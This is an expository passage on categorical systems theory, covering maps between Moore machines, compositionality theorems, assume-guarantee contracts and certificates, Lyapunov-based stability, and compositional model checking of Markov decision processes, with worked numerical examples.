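Libkind and Myers object that this approach obscures the wiring, which an operad lets us study separately and apply to different systems. The approach also requires every interface to have two ends. They discuss a network in which one node carries two labels just so that it can connect to two nodes of another network. The designer had to choose the interface with that connection in mind. With an operad, the designer can fix the interface first and specify such connections later, in the wiring.

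The two ends of an arrow do not have to represent cause and effect. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) treats the "input-output paradigm" as one of several ways to compose systems. In this paradigm, one system affects another that does not directly affect it in return.

In their basic forms, both traditions leave out maps between systems. Libkind and Myers describe two earlier attempts to add them. Baez and colleagues extended operad algebras with maps, but only between systems with the same interface. Courser allowed the interfaces to differ, but still treated systems as arrows, so the drawbacks of that approach remained.

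### Maps between systems

Libkind and Myers's *double operadic theory of systems* keeps wirings as separate objects and adds maps that can change the interface. It uses a *double category*, which has two kinds of arrows between the same objects, and squares that relate the two kinds. As Corfield explains, one kind is for composition and the other for behaviour. For Moore machines, the parts of the theory are:

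| Part of the theory | For Moore machines |
|---|---|
| Interface | A pair (*A*, *O*) |
| System | A machine with that interface |
| Interaction | A lens |
| Interface map | A function *h* from *O*₁ to *O*₂ and a function *h*♯ from *O*₁ × *A*₁ to *A*₂ |
| System map | An interface map and a function σ from *S*₁ to *S*₂ that agree with both machines |
| Interaction map | Interface maps that agree with two lenses |

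Unlike a lens, an interface map translates inputs and outputs in the same direction. For a system map to agree with both machines, two equations must hold for every state *s* and input *a* of the first machine:

*v*₂(σ(*s*)) = *h*(*v*₁(*s*))

*u*₂(σ(*s*), *h*♯(*v*₁(*s*), *a*)) = σ(*u*₁(*s*, *a*)).

The first equation requires corresponding states to have corresponding outputs. The second requires that running the first machine for one step and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the state first and then running the second machine for one step.

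A run of a machine is a map of this kind from a clock, which is a machine whose states are 0, 1, 2, …, whose output is its state, and whose only input, "tick", adds one. Such a map gives a state *s*ₙ, an output *o*ₙ and an input *a*ₙ of the target machine for each time *n*. The equations become *v*(*s*ₙ) = *o*ₙ and *u*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ) = *s*ₙ₊₁, which are exactly the conditions for a run. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and extends the result to machines that behave randomly, which requires a clock that also produces random seeds. The clock's interface usually differs from the machine's, so a theory that allowed only maps between identical interfaces would leave out most runs.

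### Why verification needs maps

Verification needs runs because a specification usually constrains every run of a system. It also needs maps between designs to express the claim that a detailed design correctly implements a simpler one. For example, the claim that the two parity counters count modulo 4 means that σ(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 2*s*₂ + *s*₁ gives a map to a true counter with states 0, 1, 2 and 3. The second equation fails in state (1, 0) on input 0, because taking the step and then applying σ gives 3, while applying σ first gives 1. For the repaired machine, the equations hold for all eight combinations of state and input.

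Maps also let us transfer proofs from one system to another. A map from a detailed machine to a simpler one turns each run of the detailed machine into a run of the simpler one. So if we prove that the simpler machine never produces a forbidden output, then the detailed machine never produces an output that the map translates to a forbidden one. Capucci and Myers include a version of this argument among their proof rules. The converse can fail, because the simpler machine may have runs that correspond to nothing in the detailed one, so a violation in the simpler machine may be a false alarm.

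The same reasoning works for connected systems. Suppose we replace each component with a smaller machine that has the same interface, and a map from each component to its replacement leaves inputs and outputs unchanged. Components and replacements in corresponding states have the same outputs, so the wiring gives them the same inputs, and they move to corresponding states again. The maps between components therefore combine into a map between the whole systems. If the maps change the interfaces, we also need an interaction map between the two wirings.

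Mapping components to smaller machines can greatly reduce the number of joint states to check. If each of ten 100-state components maps to a three-state machine, a checker only has to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states instead of 10²⁰. But a map may merge two states only if they have the same output and lead to merged states on every input, and many components have few such pairs.

Libkind and Myers mention other maps used in verification. Some include a smaller system in a larger one, and others pick out a steady state or a repeating cycle. A map can also be a Lyapunov function, which gives evidence that a system is stable.

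### Other kinds of system

The theory does not fix what a system is. Libkind and Myers construct three families of examples, which differ in how their systems connect.

Generalised Moore machines connect through lenses. They differ from ordinary Moore machines in what the update function returns:

- a set of possible next states, for a nondeterministic machine
- a probability distribution over next states, for a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which someone chooses actions but sees only the output
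- a rate of change, for a system of differential equations such as the tanks.

Systems in the second family connect by gluing. A *Petri net* consists of species and transitions that turn some collections of species into others. In one of Libkind and Myers's nets, an infection turns a susceptible person and an infected person into two infected people. In another, an infected person recovers. Gluing the nets at "infected" gives the standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. The gluing is a colimit, as it is for theories, and the wiring has no direction. A map that merges "recovered" with "susceptible" takes this model to one of a disease that people can catch again. The family also includes stock-flow diagrams and circuit diagrams.

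In the third family, systems share variables. A resistor, for example, relates a voltage to a current, and neither has to be the input. Connecting two such systems keeps only the pairs of behaviours that agree on the shared variables. This is the limit that Goguen used to combine behaviours. Libkind and Myers base this family on the control theorist Jan Willems's behavioural approach, and it also covers parts of classical mechanics.

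Mathematicians are still revising the foundations. Gluing three Petri nets together in a different order gives nets that have the same structure but may differ in their labels, so the law for nesting holds only up to relabelling. Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026), in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, acknowledge that Myers's 2021 version of the theory treated some such constructions as strictly equal. They develop a corrected version and compare it with Libkind and Myers's solution to the same problem. They conjecture that the constructions translating between the two are inverses.

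### What a compositionality theorem asserts

Libkind and Myers use *compositionality theorem* for a method of deriving facts about a composite system from facts about its components and the process that connects them. In the language of operads, it relates an algebra 𝒮 of systems to an algebra 𝒦 of facts. For each interface, a function β assigns to every system *X* the fact we want to know about it. The theorem asserts that, for every wiring *w* and all systems *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ that fit it,

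β(𝒮(*w*)(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ)) = 𝒦(*w*)(β(*X*₁), …, β(*X*ₙ)).

On the left, we connect the systems and then examine the whole. On the right, we examine each system separately and combine the results by a rule that depends only on the wiring. If the facts need their own operad, the theorem also includes a translation of the wirings.

The number of steady states satisfies an equation of this form. For a finite Moore machine, let *N*(*a*, *o*) be the number of states that have output *o* and do not change on input *a*. When the machine is inside a box with wiring *w* and *w*♯, a state *s* is steady on outside input *a* exactly when *u*(*s*, *w*♯(*v*(*s*), *a*)) = *s*. Grouping these states by the machine's own output *o*₁ gives

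*N*_box(*a*, *o*) = the sum of *N*(*w*♯(*o*₁, *a*), *o*₁) over all *o*₁ with *w*(*o*₁) = *o*.

For machines placed side by side, a joint state is steady when each machine's state is steady, so we multiply their counts of steady states. We can use these two rules to compute the steady states of any wiring of finite Moore machines.

A parity counter has one steady state for each output on input 0, and none on input 1. In Libkind and Myers's cascade, the first counter receives *a* and outputs *b*₁, and the second receives *b*₁ and outputs *b*₂. The number of steady states with these outputs is therefore *N*(*a*, *b*₁) × *N*(*b*₁, *b*₂). On input 0, this product is 1 when *b*₁ = 0 and 0 when *b*₁ = 1, so the whole has two steady states, which display 0 and 2. A true counter modulo 4 has four steady states on input 0. The theorem lets us find the wiring mistake without building the combined machine.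 For two machines with 1,000 states each, we would examine 2,000 states for each input instead of a million. The theorem does not establish whether the system ever reaches a steady state.

Some facts have no such equation. Libkind and Myers caution that we cannot always characterise the behaviour of a composite system in terms of its components. Often the components' behaviours yield only some of the behaviours of the whole, and we then have to study the difference. Corfield mentions that such gaps arise for reachability, which concerns the states a system can get into.

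Recording more about each component sometimes helps. Worst-case times alone were not enough for the text-shortening and sorting functions, but if we also recorded how long the shortened text can be and how sorting time depends on length, we could calculate a reliable upper limit on the pair's total time. But the more we record, the less work we save. If β(*X*) is the entire system *X*, the equation always holds but is useless, because we still have to examine the whole system. A useful theorem needs facts detailed enough to combine but much simpler than the systems they describe, such as what a component guarantees about its outputs when its inputs meet certain assumptions.

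## Contracts between components

A component's *contract* states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs while those assumptions hold. Designers need the assumptions because few components behave well on every possible input. The method of combining contracts is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Capucci and Myers credit to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who formulated it in 1985. Capucci and Myers express it with Moore machines and lenses, so the operation that connects the machines also combines the proofs about them.

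### Certifying a machine

Take a Moore machine with output function *v* and update function *u*. Its contract consists of a condition α on inputs and a condition γ on outputs. To prove that the machine satisfies the contract, an engineer looks for a third condition φ, which says which states count as safe. Two implications must hold for every state *s* and input *a*:

φ(*s*) and α(*a*) imply φ(*u*(*s*, *a*))

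φ(*s*) implies γ(*v*(*s*)).

The first implication means that a machine in a safe state that receives an acceptable input moves to another safe state. The second means that every safe state produces an acceptable output. The engineer therefore has to check only a single step to prove that a machine always satisfies its guarantee if it starts in a safe state and receives only acceptable inputs. The condition φ is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that anyone can check and whose existence proves the property.

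Suppose a vehicle's state is its speed *s* in metres per second, which is also its output. At each step it receives a command *m*, and its next speed is

*s*′ = 0.5*s* + 0.5*m*.

The vehicle assumes that *m* is at most 10 and guarantees that *s* is at most 10. Let φ(*s*) be the condition *s* ≤ 10. If *s* ≤ 10 and *m* ≤ 10, then *s*′ ≤ 5 + 5 = 10, so the first implication holds. The second holds because the output is *s*.

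From a standstill, with a constant command of 10, the speeds are 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. The guarantee depends on both the assumption and the starting state. A command of 30 would take the vehicle from 10 to 20 in one step. A vehicle that starts at 12 with a command of 10 slows to 11, then 10.5, and approaches 10 without reaching it, so it breaks the guarantee at every step.

The commands come from a planner whose state is a command *c* of at most 10. The planner outputs *c* and never changes it. With *c* ≤ 10 as the certificate, both implications follow immediately, and the planner needs no assumptions.

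### Certifying the wiring

When the planner and the vehicle go into a box together, someone has to show that the vehicle's inputs satisfy its assumption. Let α₁ say that the assumptions of all the machines in the box hold, and let γ₁ say that all their guarantees hold. Let α₂ and γ₂ be the contract of the box. For a wiring with outward function *w* and inward function *w*♯, Capucci and Myers require two implications, for all outputs *o*₁ of the machines and all inputs *a*₂ of the box:

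γ₁(*o*₁) and α₂(*a*₂) imply α₁(*w*♯(*o*₁, *a*₂))

γ₁(*o*₁) implies γ₂(*w*(*o*₁)).

A lens that satisfies both is a *certified lens*. Here the wiring sends *c* to the vehicle, so *m* = *c*, and the box outputs the vehicle's speed. The box has no outside input and guarantees a speed of at most 10. The whole proof has four parts:

| Part | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | If *c* ≤ 10, the output and the next command are at most 10. | The planner outputs *c* and keeps it. |
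| Vehicle | If *s* ≤ 10 and *m* ≤ 10, the output and the next speed are at most 10. | The next speed is 0.5*s* + 0.5*m*. |
| Wiring, inward | If *c* ≤ 10 and *s* ≤ 10, then *m* ≤ 10. | *m* = *c* |
| Wiring, outward | If *c* ≤ 10 and *s* ≤ 10, the box's output is at most 10. | The output is *s*. |

By Capucci and Myers's *composition rule*, certified machines connected by a certified wiring form a certified machine that satisfies the box's contract. The composite machine is in a safe state when every component is. To see why the rule holds, suppose every component is in a safe state and the box receives an input that satisfies α₂.

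1. Because the states are safe, the machines' outputs satisfy γ₁.
2. Because of these outputs and the outside input, the machines' inputs satisfy α₁.
3. Because the states are safe and the inputs satisfy α₁, the next states are safe.
4. Because the machines' outputs satisfy γ₁, the box's output satisfies γ₂.

So if the planner and the vehicle start with *c* ≤ 10 and *s* ≤ 10, the box never outputs a speed above 10. This is the box's own contract, so an engineer can use the box as a component in a larger system without looking inside it.

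The wiring implications involve only inputs and outputs, so nobody has to examine joint states. The wiring check accounts for the effects components have on one another through their declared interfaces.

It can also expose a mistake in the connection. If the planner's guarantee is a command of at most 36 kilometres per hour, the number 36 does not satisfy the vehicle's assumption, and the inward implication fails. Replacing the direct wire with a lens that divides by 3.6 fixes the connection.

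A safe system can fail the check. Suppose the vehicle's designers had written a more cautious contract, which assumes commands of at most 8 and guarantees a speed of at most 8. The planner may send 10, so the inward implication would fail, although the speed would still never exceed 10. The engineer would have to find a contract for the vehicle that allows commands up to 10.

### Why feedback is not circular

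Now suppose the planner also receives the vehicle's speed and moves its command halfway towards that speed, so that *c*′ = 0.5*c* + 0.5*s*. The planner's guarantee that *c* ≤ 10 relies on the assumption that *s* ≤ 10, and the vehicle's guarantee that *s* ≤ 10 relies on the assumption that *c* ≤ 10, so the reasoning appears circular.

The proof avoids this circle because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If both machines start in safe states, both outputs are acceptable before either machine has used its input. Each machine then receives an acceptable input and moves to a safe state, and the argument repeats. Each machine's guarantee at a given step therefore relies on the other's guarantee only from earlier steps.

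Without this delay, the conclusion can be false. For example, two components that instantly copy their input to their output each satisfy the contract "if the input is at most 10, the output is at most 10". If we connect them in a loop, both wires can carry the value 50. Neither component has violated its contract, because neither has received an input that satisfies its assumption.

The starting states still matter in the version with delay. The command and the speed each move halfway towards the other, so if both start at 20, they stay at 20 forever.

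### Transferring a certificate

Capucci and Myers's second rule, the *substitution rule*, uses the maps between machines. Suppose a map from a detailed machine to a simpler one consists of σ on states, *h* on outputs and *h*♯ on inputs. If φ certifies the simpler machine for the assumption α and the guarantee γ, then the detailed machine has:

- the certificate φ(σ(*s*))
- the assumption α(*h*♯(*o*, *a*)), where *o* is its current output
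- the guarantee γ(*h*(*o*)).

For example, a more detailed model of the vehicle might also record the distance *d* travelled and report the speed in kilometres per hour. Its state is (*s*, *d*), its output is 3.6*s*, and with steps of one second its next state is (0.5*s* + 0.5*m*, *d* + *s*). Let σ(*s*, *d*) = *s* and *h*(*o*) = *o*/3.6, and let *h*♯ leave the command unchanged. These functions satisfy the two equations for a map of machines, so the rule gives the guarantee *o*/3.6 ≤ 10, which means the reported speed never exceeds 36 kilometres per hour. The designer does not have to prove anything about the distance, although it grows without limit.

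The function *h*♯ may use the machine's output as well as its input, so a translated assumption may depend on outputs even if the original did not. Capucci and Myers therefore allow any assumption to depend on the current output.

The rule also applies to runs, since a run is a map from a clock to a machine. For a run with states *s*₀, *s*₁, … and inputs *a*₀, *a*₁, …, if φ(*s*ₙ) and α(*a*ₙ) hold, then φ(*s*ₙ₊₁) holds. This is the induction step in the argument that a certified machine stays safe forever.

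### Certified machines as machines in another category

Ordinary Moore machines consist of sets and functions. Capucci and Myers's main observation is that certified machines have the same structure in a different category. Its objects are sets with a condition on their elements. An arrow from a set *X* with condition *P* to a set *Y* with condition *Q* is a function *f* from *X* to *Y* such that *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*)). These arrows compose because, if *g* is an arrow from *Y* to a set *Z* with condition *R*, then *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*)), which implies *R*(*g*(*f*(*x*))).

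The two implications for a machine mean that its update and output functions are arrows in this category, and the two for a wiring mean that *w*♯ and *w* are arrows too. A certified wiring is therefore a lens in this category, and composing it with certified machines automatically gives a certified machine. The substitution rule needs a slightly more general construction to cover all the maps between machines.

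The same approach covers other kinds of machines once someone defines when a change of state is safe. For example, if a machine has several possible next states, the first implication can require all of them to be safe.

### Certificates for continuous systems

The speed limit is a condition that is either true or false. For systems that follow differential equations, engineers often want to know how far a disturbance can push the system and whether it returns to a steady state, or *equilibrium*. A system is *input-to-state stable* if the effect of its starting state dies away and its remaining distance from equilibrium is limited by the size of its inputs. In symbols, if the equilibrium is at 0, then for some increasing functions κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ that are zero at zero,

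|*x*(*t*)| ≤ κ₁(κ₂(|*x*(0)|)*e*^(−*t*)) + κ₃(the largest value of |*a*|).

Checking this directly would require solving the equations. A *Lyapunov function* avoids that. It is a function φ of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and that satisfies

dφ/d*t* ≤ α(*a*) − κ(φ(*x*))

for some function α that measures the size of the input and some increasing, unbounded function κ. So φ falls whenever it is large compared with the input.

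Capucci and Myers turn this into a contract by replacing conditions with sizes and implications with inequalities. The function α measures the inputs, and a function γ with γ(*v*(*x*)) ≤ φ(*x*) measures the outputs. The requirements for a wiring become

α₂(*a*₂) + κ(γ₁(*o*₁)) ≥ α₁(*w*♯(*o*₁, *a*₂))

γ₁(*o*₁) ≥ γ₂(*w*(*o*₁)).

Here κ is the *slack*, which measures how much the connection reduces the components' tendency to settle. Slacks add when systems compose, and their total must leave enough of that tendency for the whole system to settle.

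One of Capucci and Myers's examples connects two stable systems in sequence, which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag had already shown to preserve stability. The first system's output, *m*, is the second system's input. The slack must satisfy κ(γ₁(*m*)) ≥ α₂(*m*), where γ₁ now measures the first system's output and α₂ measures the second system's input. Capucci and Myers print α₁ in this condition, but their formula for the wiring requires α₂.

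The two connected salt-water tanks illustrate the calculation. Suppose each holds 10 litres instead of 100, with the same flow of 10 litres a minute. Half of the first tank's outflow now goes to the second tank, and clean water supplies the rest of the second tank's inflow. The equations for the amounts of salt become

d*x*₁/d*t* = *a* − *x*₁ and d*x*₂/d*t* = *m* − *x*₂, with *m* = *x*₁/2.

Use *x*₁² as the Lyapunov function for the first tank. Its rate of change is 2*x*₁*a* − 2*x*₁², and 2*x*₁*a* is never more than *a*² + *x*₁², so

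d(*x*₁²)/d*t* ≤ *a*² − *x*₁².

In the same way, *x*₂² changes at a rate of at most *m*² − *x*₂². The first tank's output satisfies 4*m*² = *x*₁², so we can take γ₁(*m*) = 4*m*². The second tank's input has size *m*², which is a quarter of that, so a slack of κ(*r*) = *r*/4 is enough. Three quarters of the settling rate remains, and *V* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² satisfies

d*V*/d*t* ≤ *a*² − ¾*V*.

If no more salt enters, *V* shrinks to zero. If 1 kilogram enters every minute, *V* eventually stays below any number greater than 4/3. The tanks settle at 1 and 0.5 kilograms, which gives *V* = 1.25.

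If all the outflow goes to the second tank, then *m* = *x*₁ and the required slack is κ(*r*) = *r*, which leaves none of the settling rate. The tanks are still stable, but the certificate no longer proves it. Giving the first tank more weight, with *V* = 2*x*₁² + *x*₂², leaves half of the settling rate and yields d*V*/d*t* ≤ 2*a*² − ½*V*. As with the cautious vehicle contract, the first attempt failed because of the choice of certificate.

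This quantitative version does not follow from the category of sets with conditions. Capucci and Myers had to construct it separately, partly because an ordinary lens has no place to record the slack. Their paper provides the algebra but leaves practical implementation to later work, along with requirements such as "the vehicle visits the charging station infinitely often" and any others that are neither safety conditions on states nor forms of stability.

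### Contracts as relations

An earlier categorical account describes a contract as a set of allowed pairs of inputs and outputs. In *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory*, Bakirtzis, Fleming and Vasilakopoulou adapt it from Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou (2016), in *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves*, who proved that if machines satisfy their contracts, then the machine formed by any wiring of them satisfies the composite contract. If *R* is the contract of the machines inside a box, the contract of the box contains the pair (*a*, *o*) exactly when

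(*w*♯(*o*₁, *a*), *o*₁) is in *R* for some *o*₁ with *w*(*o*₁) = *o*.

This is the formula for counting steady states, with "for some" in place of the sum. Contracts therefore form an algebra of the operad of wiring diagrams, just as machines do. Bakirtzis and colleagues also sketch a compositionality theorem connecting the two algebras. By this theorem, composing systems and then finding the strongest contract of the whole gives the same result as finding each system's strongest contract and composing those. For a component that multiplies its input by 6, the strongest contract contains exactly the pairs (*a*, 6*a*).

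Their main example is an unmanned aircraft with three components:

| Component | Receives | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Actual pitch, air speed | Predicted pitch |
| Controller | Desired pitch, predicted pitch | Control command |
| Aircraft dynamics | Control command | Actual pitch |

Bakirtzis and colleagues start from a requirement for the whole aircraft and work backwards to contracts for its components. In their illustrative example, the requirement allows air speeds from 0 to 100 kilometres per hour, desired pitches between −20 and 20 degrees, and actual pitches between −35 and 35 degrees. The limits on air speed and desired pitch must apply to the sensor and the controller, which receive those inputs. The actual pitch is both the output of the dynamics and an input of the sensor, so the overlap between the ranges allowed for each only has to be exactly −35 to 35 degrees. One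 solution is to limit the output of the dynamics to this range and let the sensor accept any pitch, and another is to limit the sensor's input and let the dynamics output any pitch.

Both solutions give the same composite contract, but in the second the dynamics could send a pitch of 40 degrees to a sensor that does not allow it, so Bakirtzis and colleagues choose the first. They caution that the algebra only describes what one can observe of a running system, and that the designer is still responsible for ensuring that the system runs.

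A certified wiring would have ruled out the second solution. If we read the sensor's input range as an assumption and the output range of the dynamics as a guarantee, the inward implication requires the sensor to accept every pitch that the dynamics may output. The relational account requires only that some pitch be acceptable to both.

Even the first solution leaves most of the proof undone. The contract for the dynamics allows any control command but requires the pitch to stay within 35 degrees. The linear model of the aircraft cannot satisfy this, because a large enough command would push the pitch past any limit. Proving that the aircraft meets the requirement would take a limit on the commands and a certificate for the states of the dynamics.

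### Contracts over intervals of time

Bakirtzis and colleagues' contracts compare inputs and outputs at a single moment. *Abstraction, Composition and Contracts* (Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan, 2018) instead describes behaviour over intervals of time. It uses a *sheaf*, which assigns to each length of time the set of behaviours that last that long. Any behaviour can be cut down to a shorter interval, and two behaviours can be joined if the first ends where the second begins. This description fits both a program that acts at fixed times and a vehicle that moves continuously, so the two can be components of the same system.

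Their example is a simplified collision avoidance system for aircraft. At regular intervals, its logic compares the altitudes and manoeuvres of two aircraft and chooses "climb", "descend" or "level flight". A pilot converts this command into an angle of the elevator, the control surface that raises or lowers the nose. Differential equations describe how the aircraft responds. The aircraft's contract requires the pitch angle to stay constant on "level flight", rise at a given rate on "climb" and fall at that rate on "descend".

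Contracts of this kind are statements in a temporal logic. A statement that holds over an interval must also hold over every part of it, so contracts can express only safety properties. "The pitch is constant" qualifies, but "the aircraft reaches 3,000 metres" does not, because a shorter part of the flight may leave out the moment it gets there. The logic also lacks the usual rule that every statement is either true or false. If an aircraft climbs for five seconds and then flies level for five, "the command is climb" is not true of the whole ten seconds, but neither is its negation, which would require that the aircraft never climbs in that time.

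Engineers can use this logic without dividing continuous motion into steps, but no algorithm can settle every question in it. Speranzon and colleagues suggest that theorem provers could help. No software for the method existed when they wrote, and they concede that it appears overwhelmingly complicated for such a simple example, with little or no gain. They state the aircraft's contract but do not prove that the two aircraft stay apart.

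### Contract theory without categories

Engineers also have a well-developed theory of contracts that does not use categories, much of it due to Albert Benveniste and colleagues. In this theory, a contract is a pair of sets of behaviours, *A* for the assumptions and *G* for the guarantees. It is convenient to add to *G* every behaviour outside *A*, since a component owes nothing when its assumptions fail. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the composite of two contracts in this form as

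*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ and *A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂).

This is the strongest contract that the whole system is sure to satisfy if each component satisfies its own. For the original planner and vehicle, which share the variable *c*, the guarantees combine to "*c* ≤ 10 and *s* ≤ 10". The assumptions become the set of all behaviours, so the whole system assumes nothing, because the planner's guarantee ensures that the vehicle's assumption holds. The composition rule gives the same conclusion.

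For the version with feedback, the formula gives a weaker combined guarantee, that either both values stay within 10 or both exceed it. The formula cannot exclude the second case, because the two instant copiers satisfy the same contracts and can both carry the value 50. Excluding it requires the starting states and the delay in a Moore machine. Category theory is not essential here, and Capucci and Myers cite earlier work on assume-guarantee reasoning for Moore machines that did not use it.

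The categorical form also covers the usual rule for replacing components. One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, and a component that satisfies the refining contract can replace one that satisfies the original. In the example, a vehicle that accepts commands up to 12 and never exceeds a speed of 9 can replace the original vehicle. In Capucci and Myers's framework, a refinement is a certificate for a wiring that puts a single machine in a box and passes everything through unchanged.

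Bakirtzis and colleagues make two main objections to the formula of Benveniste and colleagues. For example, one component might receive *x* and *y*, assume *y* ≠ 0 and output *z* = *x*/*y*, while another receives *u* and outputs some *x* greater than *u*. The formula connects them at *x* because both contracts use that name, whereas a wiring diagram could connect the second component's output to either input of the first. The formula also leaves *x* in the composite contract, as if the internal wire were an output of the whole system. The categorical formula removes *x*, so the composite contract for these components is *y* ≠ 0 and *yz* > *u*.

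Engineers can also get these conveniences by renaming variables before composing contracts and removing internal variables afterwards. In the algebra behind the contract tool Pacti, computing operations on contracts reduces to eliminating variables, according to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026).

The stronger argument for the categorical form is that the wiring has its own certificate. If an engineer rewires the same components, the proofs about each component remain valid, and the engineer only has to recheck the wiring implications. The same two rules also cover several kinds of machines, and the substitution rule carries certificates from simple models to detailed ones. The categorical form doesn't make the reasoning inside each proof easier, and someone still has to find the contracts and certificates.

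### Finding the certificates

For the vehicle, the guarantee *s* ≤ 10 also works as the certificate. In larger systems, the certificate often has to include internal details that the guarantee leaves out. Computer scientists call a condition like φ an *inductive invariant*. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) argue that such conditions are complicated mainly because every step of the entire system has to preserve them.

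Their method, which does not use category theory, divides the system into components, gives each one a contract, and searches for a local invariant that only that component's steps must preserve. Joining the local invariants with "and" gives an invariant for the whole system, as the composition rule does for the planner and the vehicle. Existing programs for finding invariants can do the search within each component.

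One of Dardik and Kang's examples is a protocol in which several databases must all commit a transaction or all abort it. In a toy version, a transaction manager waits until every database has reported that it is ready before telling them to commit. The goal is to prove that no database commits a transaction that another has aborted. Dardik and Kang use separate proofs for the manager and the databases, so that neither proof has to include the internal workings of the other part.

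They tested the method on the standard version of this protocol and on an industrial one from the database company MongoDB. They report that no existing automatic technique could find an invariant for the MongoDB protocol. They found one with their method, but only semi-automatically.

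## Probabilistic and learned components

Dardik and Kang's invariants hold on every run of a protocol. A component that depends on chance may have no useful invariant of that kind. For example, if a robot's wheels sometimes slip, its designers cannot guarantee that it will reach the door, but they may be able to prove that it will do so with a probability of at least 0.9. The guarantee about the whole system is then also a bound on a probability, and calculating it takes more than joining the components' guarantees with "and".

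A trained neural network may be deterministic, but no engineer wrote its rules to satisfy a contract. Engineers have to find a certificate for it after training, or surround it with components that keep the system safe whatever the network does.

### Joining processes that depend on chance

In each state of a *Markov decision process*, an agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the possible next states. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A model checker can calculate the highest probability with which any policy reaches a given goal.

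*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) builds large processes from small ones that have entrances and exits. Its *string diagrams* are pictures of arrows in a monoidal category. One operation joins the exits of one process to the entrances of the next, and another puts two processes side by side. Wires can run in both directions, so joined processes can form a loop, as when a robot enters a second room and then returns to the first.

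Only one part of such a system is active at a time, whereas wired Moore machines all step together. Watanabe and colleagues therefore think their diagrams suit sequential tasks better than parallel subsystems.

Consider first a part *C* whose policy is already fixed. Let *P*_*C* be the table of probabilities of reaching each exit from each entrance. If *C* leads into *D* and nothing comes back, the table for the pair is the matrix product

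*P*_*CD* = *P*_*C* *P*_*D*.

The method can also calculate expected rewards, such as the number of parcels a robot delivers. Let an entry of *R*_*C* be the probability of reaching an exit multiplied by the average reward collected on the way there. Then

*R*_*CD* = *P*_*C* *R*_*D* + *R*_*C* *P*_*D*.

For example, suppose *C* reaches its exit with probability 0.5 and collects 4 on the way, so its entry in *R*_*C* is 2. From there *D* finishes with probability 0.6 and collects 5, so its entry is 3. The formula gives 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.7. This is correct, because the robot finishes with probability 0.3 and collects 9 in total when it does, and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

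A different *C* that always reaches its exit and collects 2 would have the same reward entry, but the pair's expected reward would be 4.2. We therefore need the exit probabilities as well as the rewards of the parts to determine the reward of the whole. Category theory helped Watanabe and colleagues discover this. They were looking for a functor from processes to solutions, which requires composition operations on the solutions, and expected rewards alone do not have such operations.

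### Two doors

Now suppose that part *A* still has to choose between two policies, and that it can leave by door 1 or door 2. Part *B* then succeeds with a probability that depends on which door *A* used.

| Policy of *A* | Chance of leaving by door 1 | Chance of leaving by door 2 | Success if *B* succeeds with 0.6 from door 1 and 0.9 from door 2 | Success if these two values are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
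| Direct | 0.95 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.855 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

With the original *B*, the mixed policy is better, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. With the swapped values, the direct policy is much better, so an engineer who examines *A* alone cannot know which policy to choose. The engineer also cannot rely on maximising the chance of getting out by any door, because the direct policy has the higher chance (0.95 against 0.9) but is worse with the original *B*.

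A compositional method must therefore keep every pair of exit probabilities that might be best in some surroundings. *A* can also achieve any pair on the straight line between (0.95, 0) and (0.5, 0.4) by tossing a coin at the start. This line is *A*'s *Pareto curve*, the set of pairs for which no policy can raise one probability without lowering the other. The probability of success is a weighted sum of the two exit probabilities, so one end of the line is always at least as good as every point between the ends, and the method only needs to store the two ends.

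Earlier methods avoided the problem by restricting the parts. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) mentions a reinforcement learning method in which every part has one desirable exit and reaching any other exit counts as an error. If door 1 were the desirable exit here, *A* would choose the direct policy and the pair would succeed with probability 0.57 instead of 0.66.

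### Algorithms and running times

The 2023 program, CompMDP, computes the exit probabilities and rewards of each part for every policy that depends only on the current state. It discards a policy when another one is at least as good at every exit. The method assumes that the whole process is certain to end under every policy. If the same part occurs many times in the diagram, CompMDP solves it once and reuses the result.

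Watanabe and colleagues compared CompMDP with PRISM, an established model checker that examines the system as a whole. They used three invented but realistic problems: a robot patrolling the rooms, floors and buildings of a neighbourhood, a wholesale business dispatching items, and a network sending packets in batches.

| Benchmark | States | CompMDP | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets, four versions | 250,000 | 1–3 seconds | 56–65 seconds |
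| Patrol | 100 million | 22 seconds | No answer in 20 minutes |
| Wholesale | 50 million | 14 seconds | No answer in 20 minutes |

These times depend on how far the user divides the system. CompMDP can hand a part to PRISM instead of splitting it further, and it did so in all these runs. When it split the packet and wholesale models as far as possible, it found no answer in 20 minutes either. Reusing results for identical parts matters about as much. On other versions of the patrol, running times roughly quadrupled, from 21–30 seconds to 83–121 seconds, when the researchers withheld the information that some parts were identical.

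The main weakness of this approach is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2024 version by Watanabe and colleagues stores only the corners of each Pareto curve. If *A* had a third policy with exit probabilities (0.6, 0.2), CompMDP would keep it, since neither of the other two is at least as good at both doors. But choosing randomly between those two with suitable probabilities gives (0.6, 0.31), so the third policy can never be the best and the newer method drops it.

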